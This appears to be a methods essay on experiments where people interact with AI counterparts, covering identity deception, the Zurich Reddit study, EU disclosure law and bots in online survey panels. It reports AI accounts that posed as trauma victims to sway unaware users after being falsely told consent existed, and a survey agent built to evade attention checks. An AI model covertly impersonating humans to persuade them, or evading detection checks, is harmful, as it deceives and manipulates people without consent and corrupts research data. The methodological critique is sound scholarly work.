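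An experiment that told all participants whom they faced could not have found an advantage that exists only when people are mistaken about this. The finding also matters to participants, because those who cooperated more with the program tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

The researchers also tried an honest alternative, telling 190 participants that they were facing a bot and that, according to the data, people do better when they treat it as a human. These participants cooperated no more than those told only that their partner was a bot. But the advice was just one sentence, and a fuller explanation of the bot's strategy might have worked better.

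How much to trust the size of the effect depends on what participants believed. The researchers asked them afterwards to recall what they had read about their partner, and excluded the ten who got it wrong, along with their partners. This tested memory, but someone can remember reading "human" without having believed it, in which case the ten-point drop probably understates the effect. The data are also from December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

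The researchers concede that concealing a bot's identity requires people's consent, and that asking for it in each case would reveal the bot. They suggest that people might agree in advance to a general policy allowing concealment in some circumstances. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but note that the screen serves fairness as well as efficiency, while a hidden bot may conflict with respect and dignity. According to Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, Virginia Dignum, who studies the ethics of AI at Umeå University and was not involved in the study, thinks people should at least have the option to find out afterwards.

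Experimenters can come close to both conditions. Participants agree to take part in a study, and researchers can warn them that some information may be withheld or false, then tell them the truth in a debriefing. None of this happens when researchers put hidden AI among people who don't know there is a study.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

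The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned methods of writing comments. Some comments drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content before they were posted.

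The personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, comments based on the post alone 17%, and comments in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. The researchers conclude that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, who choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts because users had deleted the rest, and those deletions may have been related to the replies.

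The invented identities are another problem. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the moderators listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of the persuasion may have come from those life stories, which a person could also have made up.

The Reddit researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. This is reasonable given their question, which was how well AI persuades people who don't know it is there. But they didn't label any comments as AI-written, so the study can't measure how the secrecy affected persuasion. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues deceived people to compare hidden bots with disclosed ones. The Reddit study raised the ethical problems of deception without making that comparison.

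The researchers also did not have the users' consent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers informed the moderators only after the experiment, apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

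The researchers' summary states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, however, the committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, though it judged the risks minimal and saw no grounds to suppress the results.

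The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said they did so "of their own accord", and that its ethics committee intended to review such projects more strictly, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) discusses how researchers can use hidden bots responsibly. It starts from the American rules on research with human subjects, which allow researchers to skip informed consent when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to get. To keep the risk that low, it recommends using bots only in communities that already have them, making the bots behave like ordinary users, and avoiding explicit deception such as false facts or unduly personal statements. It also recommends consulting people who know the community.

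The Reddit experiment did poorly by these standards. It used human review, one of the safeguards that Krafft and colleagues suggest, but it broke the forum's ban on AI comments, and its accounts posted made-up traumatic experiences. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked beforehand. Moderators cannot consent for millions of users, but they could have refused the personas or proposed a way to tell users in advance.

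Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Economists also worry about losing the trust of subject pools, but members of those pools have signed up for research and get paid.

### What European law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious. Providers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

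According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the term "provider" covers any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that runs an AI player for an online experiment could therefore be a provider.

However, the Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a system to test whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. They do not have to disclose the AI unless they also put the system to another use. Research ethics requirements and data protection law still apply.

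It is less clear how far this protects an ordinary experiment. Many researchers now connect a commercial language model to their own game. The game may exist only for research, but the model does not, and the Commission's example concerns a system researchers developed themselves. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Most of the other false statements seem to fall outside the duty to disclose:

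- Someone who presents a person as an AI has no AI to disclose, so the bargaining experiment would be unaffected.
- The definition of an AI system leaves out simple rule-based responses, so it probably leaves out a program that copies the participant's last move.
- The duty does not cover AI-written text that a person passes on, because the reader is not interacting directly with the AI.

The Commission lists social media bots among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. A repeat of the Reddit experiment might still be exempt if the bots were used only for research, even though its subjects would not have agreed to take part. Those subjects would have to rely for protection on ethics committees, the platform's rules and data protection law, which matters when researchers infer people's ethnicity and politics from their posts. A company that tested a sales chatbot on unsuspecting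 customers could hardly claim that research was its only purpose.

If the disclosure rule gets people in Europe used to AI systems identifying themselves, they may also come to assume that a counterpart that doesn't is a person. Researchers would then find it easier to pass off a program as human, and participants who discovered the deception might be more upset.

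## Can the counterpart's identity be varied without lying?

Researchers can often vary the counterpart's identity without lying, or at least without lying unannounced. At least six methods give them some of the control that an unannounced lie would. Each has a drawback, and most let researchers answer only a narrower question than they could by lying.

| Technique | What participants read | What researchers can measure | Main cost |
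|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | "an opponent" | Behaviour effect | Participants guess who it is |
| State the odds | "a human or an AI, even chance" | Behaviour effect, and label effect if the odds differ between groups | Nobody is certain whom they face |
| Replay recorded moves | "a person" in one group, "a computer" in the next | Label effect | The counterpart cannot react |
| Train a program to imitate people | "a person" or "an AI trained to imitate humans" | Label effect, if the imitation is good | The imitation is imperfect |
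| Mix real and fictional rounds | "only one of these rounds is real" | Label effect, even with invented moves | Smaller stakes and harder instructions |
| Ask for consent to be misled | "some information may be false" | Whatever a lie could measure | Participants may doubt true statements too |

### Saying nothing, or stating the odds

The simplest approach is to describe the counterpart to every participant in the same neutral words, as Ferraz and Houf did with "an opponent", and to assign counterparts at random. This isolates the effect of the counterpart's behaviour, but researchers learn nothing about the effect of labels, and participants still make their own assumptions about what the counterpart is.

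Researchers can instead tell participants the odds, which have to be true, as in Ferraz and Houf's even-chance groups.

To measure a label effect this way, researchers vary the odds between groups. Let t be the gap between how people treat a counterpart they are sure is a person and one they are sure is a machine. Suppose that people adjust in proportion to the odds. A group told that there is a chance p of a person will then treat the counterpart better than a certain machine by pt. A group told that there is a chance p of a machine will treat it better by (1 − p)t. The difference between the groups is

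pt − (1 − p)t = (2p − 1)t

Higher odds bring the comparison closer to the full effect, but fewer participants then face the unlikely counterpart. To have 100 people face a machine while thinking it is probably a person, researchers need 100/(1 − p) participants, where p is the probability of facing a person.

| Stated chance of a person | Share of the full label effect | Participants needed for 100 to face a machine |
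|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 200 |
| 75% | 50% | 400 |
| 90% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 98% | 10,000 |

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 160 people play against a program described as human. To keep that number while truthfully telling participants that their partner was 99% likely to be human, they would have needed 16,000 participants, nearly all of them playing with other people.

People may not adjust their behavior in proportion to the chance that their counterpart is human. Someone who shares only when at least 74% sure that a person gains would behave the same way at 75% and at 99%. Researchers can partly check this without lying by telling participants who face a human that the chance of a human is 50%, 90% or 100%, and seeing whether behavior changes unusually sharply between 90% and 100%. They cannot run the same check on participants who face a machine, because telling them the chance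 is 100% would be a lie.

Participants also get clues to the counterpart's identity from its behavior. In the negotiations run by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points about 97% of the time. If one person in five opens that way, a participant who starts out 90% sure of facing a person should be 65% sure after one such opening and 28% sure after a second from the same counterpart. The counterpart's behavior can also make participants doubt a lie about its identity, but those who have never been given a reason to think about machines may take longer to suspect one.

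### Replaying or imitating earlier players

Having computers replay people's earlier decisions comes closer to what a lie achieves, which is to change the counterpart's identity while keeping its behavior the same. Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015), in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding*, had 72 participants bid against one another in groups of three. In each of 30 auctions, every bidder saw what the item was worth to them, a random amount between 11 and 110 units, and entered one sealed bid. The highest bidder won and paid their own bid. A week later, another 48 participants bid against computers that repeated the first group's bids. Both groups faced the same opposing bids and knew whether their opponents were people or computers, so no one was misinformed.

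The researchers measured heart rate and skin conductance during the auctions. Participants who faced computers were less aroused and bid less. Higher arousal was associated with lower bids against people but was unrelated to bids against computers.

Replaying worked because no bidder could respond to another. Participants learned only whether they had won and how much they had earned. In a prisoner's dilemma with 20 rounds, the program would need a recorded answer to every sequence of moves a participant might make, or more than a million answers (2²⁰ − 1). In a game with only two moves, researchers can collect the answers in advance by asking earlier players how they would respond to cooperation and to defection.

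The design did not randomly assign participants to a human or computer rival, because the two groups took part in different weeks. Participants who read "computer" may also imagine a program that calculates the best bid, rather than one that replays bids from last week's students. They may feel differently about beating the program because, unlike a human rival, it does not take home the winnings. Researchers could fix this last problem by paying the original bidder again and telling participants so.

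For games in which players react to each other, researchers can train a program on earlier players' decisions. Ferraz and Houf did this, but prices against their agents closed lower than prices between two people, even when the description was the same. Researchers therefore still have to estimate the effect of the program's behaviour. As in the bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues, the description also leads participants to expect human-like play, so the result may not apply to other AIs.

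### Playing several rounds when only one is real

Researchers can even describe things that never happened, provided participants know that some of the descriptions are fictional. The economist who honestly repeated a public goods experiment that supposedly required deception did it this way. Bardsley (2001), in *Control Without Deception*, calls his design the conditional information lottery. It adapts the common practice of paying for one randomly chosen round:

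- Participants make decisions in several rounds and see different information about the other players in each.
- They know that the information is true in only one round, that this round alone determines their pay, and that they will not find out which it was until later.
- They therefore have a reason to treat every round as the real one, since their choice matters only if it is.

With n rounds that are equally likely to be real, a participant who chooses x₁ in the first round, x₂ in the second and so on can expect

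(1/n)[u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)]

where u₁ is how much the participant values the outcome of round 1 if its description is true. The choice x₁ appears in only one term, so the best choice in round 1 is the one the participant would make if certain that its description was true.

Bardsley started from a 1994 study in which Joachim Weimann deceived participants and found that they reacted more strongly to free-riding by others than to cooperation. Bardsley's results were similar. Participants who knew nothing about the others' contributions gave at least as much as those who saw that the others had given a lot.

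The same method could test identity labels. In an ultimatum game, participants could respond to ten offers, only one of which is real. Two of the ten could be identical offers of 2 units out of 10, one from "a person" and the other from "an AI". Researchers could then compare responses to the two labels, even though nobody had made either offer.

When nine of ten rounds are fictional, a £10 game is worth only £1 per round on average, so participants may think less carefully. They may also guess which round is real. Seeing both labels in one session may lead them to exaggerate the difference, which researchers can avoid by showing each person only one label. The design is a bad fit for live conversation because a participant who notices that "a person" writes like a machine can conclude that the round is fictional and stop caring.

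Bardsley's design is easier to copy than a related one in Eckel and Wilson's *Social learning in coordination games*. According to Gneezy, participants in that study knew that some opponents were simulated, played against both real and simulated ones, and earned money only from the real ones. The paper's abstract describes a different set-up, in which participants watched an agent play who was a fellow player in one treatment but not in the other.

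### Asking people to agree to be misled

Krafft and colleagues point out that the principle of respect for persons, read strictly, rules out most deception unless people have consented to being deceived. They suggest that a website built for research, or one whose owner works with the researchers, could ask its users for blanket consent to deception. A recruitment panel could do the same when people sign up.

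*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is a recent example of advance notice. Its consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. The researchers did not hide that the conversation partner was an AI, and everyone the AI had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. The notice therefore covered the accuracy of the AI's claims but not its identity. Researchers who gave the same notice and then passed off a program as a person would still be lying, though to people who had accepted the risk.

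Consent deals with much of the ethical objection but not with the economists' practical one. If participants know that some statements may be false, the researcher can't be sure which ones they believe. General warnings rarely changed behaviour in the older studies, which is fairly reassuring. Researchers could also promise that everything about payment is true and that only descriptions of other players may be false. That promise doesn't help much in a dictator game, where the description of the receiver determines who gets the money.

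People sometimes doubt true statements even when no one has warned them about deception. In *Internet cautions*, Eckel and Wilson (2006) matched participants in two laboratories for a trust game over the internet. Those who did not believe that their partner was a real person trusted too much, because they were trusting the experimenter instead.

### True sentences that mislead

Some researchers avoid lying by choosing words that are literally true. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people prefer advice from an algorithm to the same advice from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photo and were then advised that it was 163 pounds. One group read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants. The other read that an algorithm had run calculations "based on estimates of participants from a past study",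 which was true because the algorithm averaged those estimates.

In another experiment, participants estimated how attractive one person would find another. Again one description mentioned the 48 people whose guesses the researchers had averaged, but the other said only that an algorithm had made the estimate.

Logg and colleagues concluded that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters, who relied less on the advice and were less accurate as a result. The researchers saw their wording as a way to avoid deception, but Collins disagrees because he would expect an algorithm that judges attractiveness to do something more sophisticated, such as analysing the text.

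In Gneezy's terms, the wording is not a lie, but it is deceptive if the researchers expected readers to picture something other than an average.

A practical test is whether the result would hold if participants received a full explanation. If they read "an algorithm, which took the average of 48 people's guesses" and still preferred it to "the average of 48 people's guesses", the word "algorithm" itself would matter. If the preference disappeared, the original finding would depend on a misunderstanding. The weight experiment seems more defensible on this test than the attractiveness one, because it told participants that the algorithm used people's estimates.

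The same sentence can also become more misleading over time. Collins notes that participants in 2019 might not have pictured a program that analyses text, but he would assume one in 2026. Researchers who reuse old instructions for comparability should therefore ask a few new people what they think the words mean.

One of Ferraz and Houf's descriptions, "an AI trained to play optimally", is a milder case. It fairly describes their aim, but the agent ended up playing almost exactly like the imitating one, so readers who pictured a perfect bidder were wrong.

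This matters little for Ferraz and Houf's main claim, which is about how descriptions change bidding. The wording of this description did lower prices, but that is not evidence of how people respond to an optimal machine, since nobody faced one. A longer description, such as "an AI trained on human games to favour moves that worked", would be more accurate but might have a smaller effect.

### What honest researchers cannot find out

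No truthful design can show how people behave when they are certain that a live, responsive machine is a person. Telling participants the odds that their counterpart is a person comes close if people treat 99% much like 100%, but it is expensive. The conditional information lottery can show how people behave under certainty when researchers write the counterpart's moves in advance, but it works poorly when the machine has to hold a conversation. Truthful designs therefore cannot yet test for the advantage that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found for hidden bots, which depended on play over at least 50 rounds.

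The opposite question, how people treat a person they are certain is a machine, is easier to study. In any game where players don't react to each other, researchers can have a program repeat a person's recorded moves and truthfully label the counterpart a machine. The reverse works less well. If a person passed on a machine's moves, the description "another participant" would be literally true, but readers would assume that the participant was making the decisions. Live bargaining of the kind that Godazgar and colleagues studied is also hard to reproduce, because a recording cannot respond to offers.

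Experiments that tell participants the odds of being paired with a machine can't show how people behave when that possibility hasn't occurred to them, because stating the odds raises it. Saying nothing avoids this problem only if participants would assume they are dealing with a person, and researchers can no longer safely expect that online.

### Do language models remove the excuse for fake AI?

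Researchers used to have a reasonable excuse for scripts that posed as AI, because they could not build the real thing. Collins describes how economists worked around this by training simple statistical models and calling them AI. These models usually predict much better than people, so participants do best by following them, and researchers learn little about how the two work together. Some researchers weaken the model by withholding data from it. Others put in more work, such as Lai and colleagues (2022), who built a system that classified abusive online comments and highlighted the words behind each decision.

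A language model can now do a passable job of almost any task these experiments give an AI counterpart, so few studies still need to pretend that participants are dealing with an AI. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), embedding the model in the experiment lets researchers structure and record the dialogue, which simpler set-ups do not. If a study needs only a script, researchers can truthfully call it "a computer program".

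Researchers who use a real model instead of a script mainly lose control over errors, which is why Buçinca and colleagues used a script. They can still set the error rate honestly by choosing which pictures to show. If a model names the right ingredient in 90% of pictures, it will get about 6 of 60 wrong. Participants can see those 6 and 18 that it got right, and be told truthfully that it was right on 75% of the pictures in the study. But the researchers have to take whatever mistakes the model makes, and these may fall on pictures that people also find difficult.

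Style is harder to control because a model, unlike a script, writes new words each time. Researchers can generate the text once and show it to everybody, but then the AI can no longer respond to what participants say. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, warn that output can vary between runs and depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Researchers can publish the code of a hand-written bot for others to rerun, but a company may change or withdraw a commercial model.

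Models don't automatically play like people, either. In experimental markets where people often push an asset's price to about three times its fundamental value, six language models mostly traded close to the fundamental value. Henning and Camerer expect better prompts to narrow such gaps, and cite work that has steered models towards average human play in games including the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game.

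They also suggest that researchers could present the same model as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and that a free conversation would help to hide that it is not a person. Before language models could answer participants' questions, psychologists who wanted a pseudo-human needed a script that could handle them, which limited most of these psychologists to games with a few buttons.

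## Do participants who face a person believe it?

Researchers measure a machine penalty against how people treat another person. If participants suspect that the "person" is a program, the researchers are partly comparing one machine with another. In the auction study by Ferraz and Houf, most participants who bid against a person thought afterwards that they had faced an AI. The table shows what all participants guessed after the last round.

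| Actual opponent | Guessed a human | Guessed an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person (724 participants) | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| The imitating AI (336) | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| The optimising AI (335) | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| All participants (1,395) | 21.8% | 78.2% |

Participants could tell people from AIs to some extent, since they guessed "AI" more often when they had faced one. But 61.4% of those who had truthfully read that their opponent was human still guessed AI. Among those who faced a person after reading a vaguer description, the share was about 74%, calculated from the published counts. Explicitly stating that the opponent was human may therefore have convinced only about one more participant in eight.

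The set-up may have encouraged suspicion. Participants saw only their opponent's bids and could not talk. Before reading about the opponent, they had passed a CAPTCHA and answered questions about their attitudes to AI and how often they used it. The final question offered them money to say whether the opponent was a human or an AI, which may have led those who had read that it was human to conclude that the instructions were a trick.

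### What doubt does to the measured gap

By the earlier formula for disbelief, if a share d of participants doubt the "AI" label and a share e doubt the "human" label, the measured gap is only 1 − d − e of the true gap. In the auction, about 10% of the people who faced an agent guessed that they had faced a human, and 61% of those who had read "a human" guessed an AI. If those guesses matched what people believed while bidding, a comparison of the two labels would capture 1 − 0.10 − 0.61, or 29%, of the true gap, so the true gap would be about three and a half times the measured one.

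That is probably close to a worst case, because participants guessed only after 30 rounds. But much lower levels of doubt could still mislead researchers who compare studies from different years. Suppose people always cooperate 20 percentage points less with a counterpart they are sure is a machine, and nobody doubts the "AI" label. If the share who doubt the "human" label rises from 5% to 50%, the measured penalty falls from 19 points to 10. Researchers would conclude that people had become more willing to cooperate with machines, when the only change was that more participants doubted their counterpart was human.

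The formula assumes that participants who doubt they face a person behave exactly as they would with a machine, but doubt can have other effects. A player in a dictator game who thinks nobody is there has little reason to give, a problem that Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore raised in *Some doubts about measuring self-interest using dictator experiments* (2001). In Eckel and Wilson's internet trust game, however, doubt about the partner raised trust. Doubt can therefore make people look more or less generous than they are.

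### Why the label still changed how people bid

Telling participants that their opponent was or might be human raised prices in the auction, although most participants eventually guessed that they had faced an AI. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the effect does not require people to believe their opponent is human. They suggest that merely thinking the opponent could be a person may make people more competitive.

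The guesses don't rule out the simpler explanation that the label made participants think a human was more likely without changing their final guess. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a human and someone who thinks the chance is 45% will both guess "AI", but the second may bid more like someone facing a person. The effect could also come mainly from the 39% of people in the "human" group who guessed a human.

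Beliefs may also have changed during play. Suppose a participant starts out 70% sure of facing a person, and in each round sees something that seems 5% more likely to come from a program than from a person. After 30 rounds, the odds of a program have risen by a factor of 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, and the participant is 65% sure of facing a program. If many people had changed their minds like this, the effect of the label should have faded. Ferraz and Houf's estimates for individual rounds vary without a clear pattern, which neither supports nor excludes this explanation. They acknowledge that a guess made after play cannot show what participants believed while bidding.

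### Are there really programs in online panels?

A participant told that their partner is "another participant" might doubt it because researchers sometimes lie, or because the other participant might be using AI. The second worry has grown quickly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program built to take surveys by itself. It keeps a consistent invented identity and types its answers one key at a time with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question asked people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

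This shows that a program can complete a survey, but not that this happens often. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that finishing one survey is much easier than joining a panel and keeping an account there undetected, since the better panels check identities and track behaviour across studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have some stake in the answer.

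The best estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. Some tests were useless because too many real people failed them. Five worked well, including instructions in transparent text that only a program would read and measures of typing rhythm. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly above the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

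One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection completely. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. But costs may fall, and people who want to distort results may not care about profit.

Other studies also find little automation on the better panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and built the detection tool, which outsiders cannot check. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, looked for people who take part themselves but get help from a chatbot. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with 712,930 of the workers'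 submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of these, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Many of the workers also used other AI services, whose use the study could not track.

In games, one automated participant spoils the data of whoever is paired with it. If 6% of a panel's members were programs, about 88% of randomly matched pairs would contain two people (0.94²). If 41% were programs, only about 35% of pairs would. Researchers who recruit from a panel with many programs may therefore be wrong to call their comparison group human, whatever its members believe.

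Ferraz and Houf recruited on Prolific, though, where programs seem far too rare to justify the 67% who took a person for an AI. Participants do not know how common programs are and may judge from their own habits. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, and people who have done this may assume that others do too. Some people also behave like bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

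Participants may suspect that their partner is a language model, or that the experimenter has supplied one, and change how much they cooperate, trust or disclose. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) call this "anticipatory spillover" in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, and warn that stricter checks against bots may make it worse by reminding people that bots are a possibility.

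The checks don't catch everyone either. An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study that contained a hidden request for the irrelevant word "hazelnut". The word appeared in the answers of 16 participants, but only 2 of them had a suspicious score on an automatic bot detector. Several other participants passed every check and still gave identical nonsensical answers.

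### Would a conversation reassure them?

In the auction, participants had little to judge by except the timing and size of bids. Letting them talk may not solve this, because real people often fail to convince others that they are human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had participants exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the program was GPT-4.5 with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, participants took the real person for the machine 73% of the time. With the same instructions, participants chose GPT-5 as the person in 59% of 15-minute games. Without those instructions, they chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time, so a researcher who simply connects a model to a game may get a less convincing partner.

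The people in that study knew that one of the two was a machine. In Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, nobody had mentioned AI teammates to the 786 participants, who worked on tasks in groups of three by text chat. Asked afterwards, they identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI. They also identified 27.6% of the human teammates as AI and only 56% as human, and answered "not sure" for most of the others.

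Participants in that study were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, and often mentioned speed or a scripted style when they called someone an AI. These clues were poor ways to tell AI teammates from human ones, although a computer could do so well from the conversations. A person who clicks quickly in an auction might arouse the same suspicion.

Two smaller studies suggest the same. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts in a Finnish version of the Turing test were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. In *AI or Human?* (2025), participants judged whether a person or an AI was operating a robot. They mistook a person for an AI in 50 of 136 judgments and an AI for a person in only 15, perhaps because people expect a machine to be controlling a robot.

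### How to find out what participants believe

Researchers use several kinds of question, and they measure different things.

| Method | Typical question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation check | "How did we describe your opponent?" | Tests memory, not belief |
| Suspicion check | "Did you doubt what we told you?" | People hide doubts, or invent them because the question suggests it |
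| Paid guess | "Was it a human or an AI?" | Hides how sure people are |
| Paid probability | "How likely is it that your opponent was human?" | Harder to explain |

Whichever method researchers use, they should ask whether participants believe the label in both the human and AI conditions, which the bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues did not do. Offering a "not sure" option also helps. In the study by Yan and colleagues, 16% of judgments were "not sure", and a forced choice would have hidden that uncertainty by recording them as errors or lucky guesses.

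Asking for a probability is more informative, and researchers can pay for it in a way that rewards honesty. Suppose a participant reports a chance r that the opponent is human, and can earn up to 20 pence. The researcher pays 20[1 − (1 − r)²] pence if the opponent was human and 20[1 − r²] pence if it was an AI. A participant who really believes the chance is p can expect

20[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²]

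which is highest when r = p. Someone who is 45% sure therefore does best on average by saying so. The incentive is weak, though. Misreporting by an amount p − r costs 20(p − r)² pence on average, so a participant who says 65% instead of 45% loses less than a penny. People who dislike risk will also shade their answers towards 50%, where the payment is the same either way.

The timing of the question matters as much as the wording:

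- Asking before play records what participants made of the description, but may plant a doubt that they would not otherwise have had, and so change how they play.
- Asking during play shows how beliefs develop. It interrupts the game, however, and repeated questions keep the issue in participants' minds.
- Asking after play cannot affect earlier decisions, but the answers also reflect the opponent's moves, how well participants did, and any wish to justify having been selfish.

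Researchers can measure how asking early affects play by putting the question to a random half of participants and comparing their play with that of the rest. Ferraz and Houf suggest asking during play, to see whether a description changes expectations before behaviour diverges.

### Why dropping the doubters can create a penalty

Removing participants who disbelieve the description and analysing only the rest can produce an apparent machine penalty where none exists.

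Suppose 200 people each divide 10 units with a receiver. A random half read that the receiver is "a person", and the other half that it is "an AI". Each group contains 50 trusting people, who give 4 units to anyone, and 50 sceptical people, who give 1 unit to anyone, so the label has no effect. The sceptics who are told they face a person doubt it, but everyone who is told they face an AI believes it.

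| | Read "a person" | Read "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trusting people | Believe it, give 4 | Believe it, give 4 |
| 50 sceptical people | Doubt it, give 1 | Believe it, give 1 |
| Average for everyone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average without the doubters | 4 | 2.5 |

Excluding participants who doubted that they faced a person creates an apparent penalty of 1.5 units against the AI. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but the researchers then removed the less generous half of the group that faced a person. If the doubters had been the more generous half, excluding them would have made participants look kinder to the AI than to a person.

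Removing the same number of people from each group would not necessarily keep the groups comparable, since the people who doubt "a person" may differ from those who doubt "an AI". Excluding people who fail a memory check carries a milder version of this risk. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* excluded participants who could not identify their two opponents' labels after the final round. Remembering one "Human" and one "AI" is probably harder than remembering two of the same label, so the check may have removed more inattentive people from the groups that saw one of each.

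The safest alternative is to keep all participants in the main analysis. In the example, this gives the correct answer of zero. More generally, it measures the effect of the description on everyone who reads it, including those who do not believe it, which is what an organisation deciding how to label its chatbot would want to know.

To estimate the effect of the belief itself, researchers can keep every participant and correct for disbelief by dividing the measured gap by 1 − d − e. This works only if the label affects behaviour solely by changing that belief, which Ferraz and Houf doubt, and if researchers measure what people believed when they made their decisions. Using a guess made after 30 rounds could make the result badly wrong.

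Researchers who have already dropped people from one group can still work out how much the exclusions might matter. In the example, they kept only half of the "person" group, so they can compare that half with the most generous half of the "AI" group and then with the least generous half. The first comparison gives a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 3. The true penalty lies within that range as long as everyone who believes "a person" would also have believed "an AI". Because the range includes 0, the exclusions could account for all of the reported 1.5.

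Researchers have good reason to remove automated participants from a study of people. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as significantly more ethical than in-person respondents did, but the difference was no longer significant without the flagged responses. Removing participants who fail a bot test cannot make the groups differ systematically if the test comes before random assignment. After assignment, a program or a distracted person may be more likely to fail in one condition than in the other.

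## Are the stakes large enough to trust the results?

A participant who believes everything in the instructions may still not care much how the game ends, especially when a generous choice and a selfish one differ by only a few pence.

### When does money control what people do?

Economists pay participants because of an idea called induced value, which Vernon Smith set out in 1976. Researchers can't observe how much somebody wants a token, but they can fix its value by promising to exchange it for cash. As Gneezy notes, Smith emphasised three conditions for this to work:

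- Monotonicity means that participants prefer more money to less.
- Salience means that participants' pay depends on their choices, and that they understand how.
- Dominance means that differences in pay outweigh anything else participants care about during the experiment, such as the effort of thinking or a wish to finish early.

A flat fee fails the salience condition because participants earn the same amount whatever they choose. Many studies in which the AI is only a label also fail it because, as Alekseev and Strobel point out, participants' choices have no consequences. The group bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues is an exception, since its AIs were only labels but the players earned real money. A game for pennies meets the monotonicity and salience conditions but may fail dominance, because the rewards may be too small to outweigh participants' other motives.

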